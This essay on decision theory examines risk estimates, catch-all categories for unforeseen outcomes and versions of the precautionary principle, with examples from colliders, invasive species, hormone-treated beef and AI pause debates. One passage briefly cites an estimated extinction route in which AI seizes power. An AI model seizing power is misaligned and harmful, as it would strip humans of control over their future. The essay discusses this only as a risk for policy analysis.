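In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule doesn't always hold. They imagine someone whose partner claims to be working late but is then seen entering a friend's house. The person suspects an affair until somebody suggests that the two might be planning a surprise birthday party. That possibility makes an affair less likely compared with an ordinary friendship, so the relative probabilities of the old explanations should change.

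If the chemical plant's designers forgot about groundwater, they may also have been careless about explosions. Mira could then reasonably raise the chance of an explosion relative to the chance that the plant is safe. Someone who thought the omission was an isolated slip could keep the old ratio. So two people who started with the same 10% estimate could react differently to the same discovery.

The central idea of Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* is that people can often predict that they will discover new possibilities, even though they can't predict what those possibilities will be. Steele and Stefánsson think people can plan for such surprises by using a catch-all, a category for possibilities they can't describe. But they doubt that a rational person must always have one, since such a category is hard to define.

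In one example, set in Australia in the 1920s, a conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth that might eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The conservationist has considered whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it might eat native plants instead. The real moth got rid of the cactus, but some other animals that people brought to Australia to control pests did a lot of harm.

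To decide, the conservationist has to put some value on "something else". Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, suggest imagining someone with the same preferences and beliefs who is aware of more possibilities. How would that person value the outcome? If several answers are possible, the conservationist should average them:

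current value = the sum of P(v⁺) × v⁺(outcome).

Here each v⁺ is a way the better-informed person might value the outcome, and P(v⁺) is its probability. This simple version assumes that greater awareness will change the conservationist's values for the outcomes but not the probabilities of the listed events or the catch-all.

Suppose Mira and Jonas both see a 70% chance that releasing the moth will be worth 10, a 20% chance that it will be worth −1 because the moth ignores the cactus, and a 10% chance of something else. Doing nothing is worth 0. Jonas thinks a better-informed person would be equally likely to value the surprise at 10 or −60, which averages −25. Releasing the moth is then worth

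0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 25 = 4.3,

so he releases it. Mira thinks there is an 80% chance that the better-informed value would be −90 and a 20% chance that it would be 10, which averages −70. Releasing the moth is then worth −0.2, so she doesn't. They agree about every probability in the original list and about the 10% chance of a surprise, and disagree only about how bad the surprise would be.

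They have to state that disagreement to use the method, but the method doesn't show who is right. The history of introduced species would help them decide in this case. They would have much less evidence about a technology with no close precedent.

### Holding back can bring surprises too

Familiar choices also have consequences that nobody has thought of, so a catch-all does not necessarily count against a new one. *Beyond Uncertainty* gives the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904. Some people thought importing coal was a reasonable alternative, since most of Europe relied on it. They were not considering coal's effect on the climate, so they missed a danger of coal and a benefit of hydropower.

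The precaution inequality can account for both. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 4%, and Mira adds 3 percentage points to the risk without the precaution to allow for dangers nobody has listed. If the precaution would avoid all of those dangers, it reduces the risk by 9 points instead of 6. If it would leave them in place or replace them with equally large unknown dangers, the risk with the precaution rises to 7% and the reduction is still 6 points. Unknown dangers strengthen the case for a precaution only if it removes more of them than it adds.

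Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to answer the objection that their formula would forbid people to drop a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but nobody has a plausible account of how it would, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. With the colliders, people had described specific ways that running them could destroy the Earth, but no comparable way that leaving them off could.

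Kent accepted that collider research might have unforeseen benefits, such as a discovery that saved a great many lives, and that the chance of such a discovery might not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. The research might also lead to other unforeseen harms. Someone who thinks science has mostly done good could expect the benefits to outweigh these harms and count the difference in the collider's favour. In Kent's view, that expected benefit could justify taking a risk but could not make the risk negligible.

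A technology's unexpected benefits and dangers may not always cancel out, because extinction is permanent, while people can often still enjoy the unexpected benefits after a delay. The exception is people who die before an unexpected cure arrives.

### Does the 10% already include these doubts?

When the estimated risk is already 10%, a small chance of error in the calculation makes little difference. Ord and colleagues say it might raise the figure to 10.001%. A 10% risk is also too large to raise the problem known as Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss seems to justify almost any sacrifice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

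The chance of a flaw in an argument about AI could be much larger than one in a thousand, though. Suppose an argument gives a 10% risk and has a 20% chance of being flawed. If the risk given a flaw is 50%, the total is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%.

If the risk given a flaw is only 1%, the total falls to 8.2%. So at this level of risk, doubting the argument can make a person more worried or less worried.

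Before making any such correction, people need to know whether somebody has already made it. A figure from a technical report usually assumes that the report's argument is sound. A personal estimate may already allow for mistakes and forgotten dangers. Suppose Mira and Jonas both say 10%, and both would go ahead with a technology if the risk were below 12%:

| | Dangers they can name | Allowance for mistakes and surprises | Total | Decision |
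|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 7% | 3% | 10% | Go ahead |
| Jonas | 10% | 3%, which he had not included | 13% | Hold back |
| Mira, if she counts her doubts twice | 7% | 3% + 3% | 13% | Hold back |

Jonas is right to raise his figure. But if Mira hears his reasons and adds another 3 points to her own figure, she counts the same doubts twice and will reject a technology she should accept by her own standards.

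Mira could still hold back at 10% if she is averse to ambiguity or accepts a principle against risking ruin. Either would give her a reason to treat a 10% risk more cautiously without pretending that it is 13%.

People who want to go ahead can also count the same doubt twice, which makes the risk look too low. For example, a forecaster might lower an estimate from 20% to 10% because the arguments are speculative, and a reader might then halve it again for the same reason.

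It isn't always clear which dangers an estimate includes. In the 2025 discussion about pausing AI, the supporter of a two-year pause calculated a risk of about 6% for just one route to extinction, in which AI seizes power. If someone else's 6% covers every route, including any that nobody has thought of, the supporter probably sees more danger overall.

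## What does the precautionary principle say once the estimate is agreed?

Mira could fully agree that a technology has a 10% risk of disaster and still reject it because she accepts the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against serious harm before there is scientific certainty. Supporters often cite asbestos. Governments waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent the damage.

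The precautionary principle was written for dangers that nobody could reliably estimate. It isn't obvious what it adds when Mira and Jonas already agree on an estimate.

### Three versions

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" that protect the environment. They can still decline to act for other reasons, such as cost. If Mira thinks a precaution would cut a 10% risk to 4% and Jonas thinks it would cut the risk only to 9%, both can accept Principle 15. Jonas can still oppose the precaution because he doesn't think it is cost-effective.

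The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) is a stronger version, written by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at a meeting in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, and doesn't require the harm to be serious or the precautions to be cost-effective. It puts the burden of proof on the people who propose the activity and requires that the people it might affect have a say. In the preamble, the signatories complain that decisions based on risk assessment have failed to protect people and nature, so they probably would not have considered an agreed estimate enough to decide what to do.

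The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets limits on what officials may do in the principle's name. Their measures should be:

- proportional to the level of protection that the EU has chosen;
- free of discrimination;
- consistent with similar measures;
- based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting;
- open to review as the science improves.

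Proportional measures don't aim at zero risk, and a total ban is only sometimes justified. Officials can also respond to a threat by paying for research, warning the public or deciding to do nothing. Comparing costs and benefits involves more than money, and health takes priority over economic considerations.

### A choice, a burden of proof and a standard of evidence

The precautionary principle can combine a rule for choosing, a burden of proof and a standard of evidence, though people often argue about it as if it were a single rule.

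Suppose a government's rule is to allow a pesticide only if the risk of serious harm is below 1%. Studies put the risk between 0.5% and 3%, so nobody can show whether it is below the limit. The pesticide will then be kept off the market if the manufacturer has to prove that it is safe, but allowed if the government has to prove that it is dangerous.

Suppose a better study makes scientists 90% sure that the risk is below 1%. Whether the manufacturer has proved its case depends on the standard of evidence. That level of confidence is enough if the government requires 80%, but not if it requires 99%.

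Supporters of making manufacturers prove safety usually have a threshold below absolute certainty in mind, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Critics sometimes assume that absolute certainty would be required, which no manufacturer could provide. The EU already puts the burden of proof on companies that sell medicines, pesticides and food additives. For most other products, consumers have to show the danger, although officials can shift the burden in particular cases, as EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains. The burden also affects how much anyone learns about the risk, because a company that must prove safety has a reason to pay for studies, while a company whose product is legal until someone proves it harmful may prefer not to investigate.

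When everyone puts the risk from an AI system at 10%, its developer can't prove that the risk is below 1%. But Mira and Jonas could still disagree about whether the developer must show that going ahead is safe or the government must show that slowing down would make AI much safer. In the first case, the developer will have to wait. In the second, Jonas's doubts may be enough to stop the slowdown.

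### Does an agreed number switch the principle off?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, officials should invoke the principle only when scientists cannot determine the risk "with sufficient certainty". Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, describes this as the usual view among philosophers too. On this view, if a disaster depended on the roll of a fair ten-sided die, the principle would not apply.

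A reliable estimate makes the Rio version of the precautionary principle unnecessary, because nobody can use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. This doesn't weaken the case for government action, since a known 10% risk is usually a better reason to act than a suspected one. Many people already thought governments should prevent known harms, and the principle extended this duty to uncertain ones.

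Agreement on an estimate doesn't make it reliable. If Mira and Jonas both guess 10%, they have no more evidence than if they had guessed differently. The Commission's condition concerns the evidence, so the precautionary principle would still apply, even if every expert made the same guess.

People's reason for accepting the precautionary principle determines whether they should also follow it when the probability is well known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two possible reasons. Ambiguity aversion gives no reason for extra caution once the probability is known, but the risk avoidance that Buchak's theory allows still does. Solid evidence for the 10% should therefore persuade Mira to accept Jonas's view if she is only averse to ambiguity, but not if she avoids risk.

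### Avoiding the worst outcome

A common decision rule based on the precautionary principle is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Unlike the maxmin rule for ambiguity, maximin ignores probabilities.

Maximin is a poor rule for everyday use. Suppose one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the second is 99% likely to pay 15. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

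1. Nobody has reliable probabilities.
2. The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that caution guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

A well-supported estimate of 10% fails the first condition, but a shared guess meets it. People who want different things from AI disagree about whether the second condition holds. In an earlier example, Mira rated life as it is at 95 out of 100 and Jonas rated it at 60. Mira might care little about the remaining 5 points, but Jonas cares a lot about gaining 40. Gardiner similarly thinks that, on climate change, people disagree about whether the conditions hold rather than about the rule.

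The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. Nearly every decision rule recommends a precaution that requires giving up very little and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so Gardiner's rule gives little guidance about harder cases. *There is no core to precaution* argues that several practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does, and that no single rule could capture them all.

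People can also disagree about which option avoids the worst. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that people might save by adding iron acetate. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, which counts as −5, while the death of the lake counts as −12. Scientists have three theories:

| | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
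| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the choice is to do nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. Another rule, minimax regret, is to pick the option with the smallest possible shortfall from the best choice under each theory. Under this rule, the choice is to add iron, which could fall short by at most 5, while doing nothing could fall short by 7. Hansson defends maximin as the precautionary choice, while the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke defend minimax regret.

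Even if researchers agreed on the chance that the lake will die if people do nothing, that would not settle what to do, because the lake might die whatever people do.

### Proportion or ruin

Steel treats the principle as a template with three blanks: how serious the harm is, how strong the evidence is, and what precaution to take. Two requirements, consistency and efficiency, limit how the blanks can be filled. Under consistency, the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. Under efficiency, people should choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test. Steel suggests starting with a safety target, then using the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

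In 2014 Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare events with huge effects, and four colleagues proposed a much stricter version of the precautionary principle for a narrower set of dangers. They applied it only to ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread through the whole world. They argued that people should not weigh costs against benefits at all for such harm.

Supporters of the precautionary principle mainly argue that people take risks repeatedly. If humanity takes a 10% risk of ruin ten times, it has only a 35% chance of surviving. Even a risk of one in 1,000 leaves only a 37% chance after 1,000 repetitions. Anyone who keeps taking risks like these will eventually lose everything, even if each one is small.

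But the risks may shrink. If the first is 10% and each later one is half the size of the one before, the chance of surviving them all is about 81%. People might also take one such risk and then stop. The argument is a good reason to distrust a policy of accepting "just one more" small risk of extinction, but it doesn't prove that a single gamble is never worth taking.

An agreed estimate doesn't switch this version off, because it depends on the kind of harm and not on a lack of probabilities.

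### One launch, two versions

Suppose everyone agrees that launching an advanced AI system today carries a 10% risk of extinction. A two-year delay would cut the risk to 4%, and a permanent ban would remove both the risk and all the benefits. Suppose also that a government using Steel's version has set a safety target of 5%.

| Option | Risk of extinction | Cost | Steel's version | Ruin version |
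|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10% | None | Reject | Reject |
| Delay for two years | 4% | Moderate | Choose | Reject |
| Ban permanently | 0% | Very high | Safe enough, but costs more than a delay | Choose |

Both versions forbid the launch but recommend different alternatives. Steel's version depends heavily on the 5% target, which comes from neither Steel nor the science. With a 1% target, his version would recommend the ban too. A government that accepted a 4% risk of extinction would also be far more tolerant of risk than Kent wanted governments to be about particle colliders.

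Suppose a permanent ban would leave humanity with a 3% risk of dying out from an engineered disease that the AI could have prevented. If the 4% estimate for a delay already covers every danger, Steel's version still recommends the delay, but the ruin version now forbids all three options.

### Does the principle forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection is that strong versions of the principle always rule out every option. If any possible risk to health, safety or the environment requires regulation, so do the risks that regulation creates. A government could not allow a pesticide that might be harmful, but it also could not ban it if a ban might make food too expensive for poor people. Sunstein thinks weak versions avoid this problem only by being trivial, since no sensible person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution.

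One reply is that far-fetched risks shouldn't count. Steel attributes this reply to several sources, including *Five charges against the precautionary principle* by Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002). But he points out that it fails whenever the precaution's side effects are also realistic. In the debate about pausing AI, people have described plausible dangers both of pausing and of not pausing.

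Per Sandin also suggested considering only the danger a precaution is meant to address. Doctors who give antibiotics before surgery are taking a precaution against infection, so the spread of resistant bacteria would not count against doing so. Steel rejects this because he sees no justification for ignoring a serious and plausible harm.

Others appeal to the idea that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel answers that a government also acts when it regulates, so this idea counts against harmful regulations as much as against harmful products.

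Steel's own reply is the consistency requirement, which keeps the principle from contradicting itself. It works when the danger on one side is larger or better supported, but it helps less when the two sides are evenly matched. If going ahead and pausing each carried a 10% risk of extinction, with equally good evidence, any version of the principle that forbade one would forbid the other. Steel could not consistently recommend either, so people would have to make some of the hardest choices by comparing the options in another way.

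The charge that the principle is trivial is easier to answer. Governments have often used a lack of proof as a reason to wait, even when there was already some evidence of harm. Steel also examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that many had led to no regulation, or only to mild measures such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. He thinks delay is especially likely when an influential group would gain soon and the harm is uncertain or distant. These conditions fit the AI industry fairly well, though some people who expect harm from AI expect it within a decade.

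### Small steps and safety caps

Martin Peterson, who helped write the 2002 defence, published a proof in 2006 that the principle conflicts with ordinary requirements of rational choice. Stefánsson reached a similar result from weaker assumptions in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018). Under the version they examine, people should prefer the safer of two options if the other is *sufficiently* more likely to end in a given catastrophe.

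Suppose policy A has a 10% risk of catastrophe, B has a 12% risk and C has a 14% risk, and each brings much larger benefits than the one before. Suppose also that the precautionary principle requires people to prefer the less risky of two policies, whatever the benefits, when the risks differ by at least 3 percentage points. B is only 2 points riskier than A, so people can take its benefits into account and judge it at least as good. They can judge C at least as good as B for the same reason. But C is 4 points riskier than A, so the principle requires them to prefer A to C. Their preferences then form a cycle. Agreeing on the probabilities doesn't prevent this, because everyone in the example already knows them.

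The proof assumes that a large enough benefit can sometimes make up for a small increase in catastrophic risk. Boyer-Kassem rejects Peterson's version of this assumption because he thinks the point of the principle is that some outcomes are too bad to trade against ordinary benefits. Stefánsson finds a refusal of all such trades too implausible to take seriously. For example, he wrote that in 2018 most people who knew about AI's existential risks still happily supported AI research because it promised fewer road deaths and better medical diagnoses. He is probably right that they accepted some extra risk, but many of them may have thought it was far below 10%.

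Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson assumes people can list all the possible outcomes, even though the principle matters most when they can't. This is a fair point about the proof's limits, but it is little help to people who have already agreed on the probability of a particular disaster.

Steel takes Stefánsson's results to show which standard rules of decision theory he must give up. The relevant one here is that if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. Giving it up has a serious drawback, because people who follow Steel might then have no best option to choose.

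A fixed cap on risk avoids the circle. But Stefánsson proves that every part of a plan can fall within a cap while the whole plan exceeds it, even if the parts don't affect one another. The AI Futures Project's proposed cap of 1% a month for each leading company has this problem. If five companies each ran an independent risk of 0.9% a month, each would be under the cap, but the total risk would be about 4.4% a month. To avoid such conflicts, Stefánsson says, a planner would have to consider everything at once, including every chemical that any farmer might ever want to use. That isn't feasible for chemicals, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so a government could cap their total risk and divide it among them, as long as it reduced their shares when new companies joined.

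### How much risk is too much?

Governments disagree about where to set the cap even when they discuss the same evidence. In the 1980s the European Community banned growth hormones in cattle, and in 1989 it began blocking imports of beef from treated cattle. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the hormones, said the meat was safe and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

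George Lucier, one of the scientists advising the WTO, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that hormones in meat would cause one of those cases. Two governments could accept that estimate and still disagree about whether it justifies a trade barrier. One might think a single case among 110,000 is too few, while the other might think even one avoidable cancer is too many when the benefit is slightly cheaper beef.

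WTO rules allow both views. As the Commission points out, each member may choose its own level of protection and may act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient. Otherwise it must base its food safety measures on a risk assessment. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the European ban because the Europeans had not properly assessed the risk from hormone residues in meat. The judges gave little weight to Lucier's estimate because it did not come from his own research on those residues. They also held that the precautionary principle did not override the duty to assess the risk.

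A government can also exaggerate how much it dislikes a risk to protect its own producers. The complainants against Europe's beef ban pointed out that Europe still allowed a suspected carcinogen in pig feed. The judges agreed that the difference in treatment was arbitrary, but did not conclude that the ban was disguised protectionism. The Commission's tests of consistency and non-discrimination can help reveal this kind of exaggeration, because they compare what a government says about one risk with how it treats others.

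Europe kept its ban on hormone-treated beef, and in 1999 the WTO let the United States impose extra duties on $116.8 million of European goods a year. Ten years later the two sides reached a deal in which Europe could keep the ban but would let in more hormone-free beef. They settled the trade dispute without agreeing on how much risk was acceptable.

### Values inside the number

The Commission calls the choice of an acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility", which suggests that scientists should estimate the risk and politicians should decide what to do about it. The philosopher Richard Rudner challenged that division in 1953. He argued that scientists have to decide when they have enough evidence to accept a claim, and that how much they need depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. They should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison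 than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

The break-even formula for false alarms and missed dangers quantifies Rudner's point. If wrongly calling the drug safe would be 999 times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, scientists should be at least 99.9% sure before calling it safe. If wrongly approving the buckles would be only four times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, being 80% sure is enough.

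Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report that the drug has a 0.5% chance of being poisonous and let someone else decide. This would keep the 10% estimate Mira and Jonas agree on free of values. But Rudner had already argued that scientists must decide when they have enough evidence to report one probability rather than another.

Heather Douglas, another philosopher, showed in 2000 that such decisions can arise while scientists are still classifying their data. Three groups of pathologists had examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were hard to classify, and calling every doubtful case a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous than calling none of them tumours. Anyone who later calculates a probability from those counts includes that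 choice in the result, perhaps without knowing it.

Regulators sometimes build in caution on purpose. To set a safe dose of a chemical for people, they commonly take a dose that seemed safe in animals and divide it by 100. The Commission warns against confusing this with the precautionary principle, which officials apply later, when deciding what to do. If Mira and Jonas get their 10% from a report that deliberately errs on the high side, they should find out by how much before they add any caution of their own.

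Estimates of AI risk leave even more room for such choices than slides do, because forecasters must decide which arguments to take seriously. Two forecasters could both say 10% even if one counted every doubtful argument as a danger and the other ignored them all.

### The principle in arguments about AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Like the Wingspread statement, it puts the burden of proof on developers and gives the public a say. Its standard of evidence is high but vague, since scientists could agree that something was safe without agreeing on how small the risk had to be.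 Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign the statement, and might not disagree until somebody proposed lifting the ban.

Irving's 2026 case for an immediate pause is closer to the Rio version, because he doesn't want governments to wait for scientists to agree.

US Vice President JD Vance took the opposite side at a summit in Paris in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. His argument puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. An agreed 10% risk of extinction would be a strong answer to his warning, because extinction would end the AI industry too.

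Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is harder to answer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile, and that governments should instead help people and institutions withstand attacks and accidents. Like Sunstein, they worry about the dangers precautions create. Someone who accepts both their argument and the Wingspread burden of proof could ask supporters of a ban to show that the ban itself is safe.
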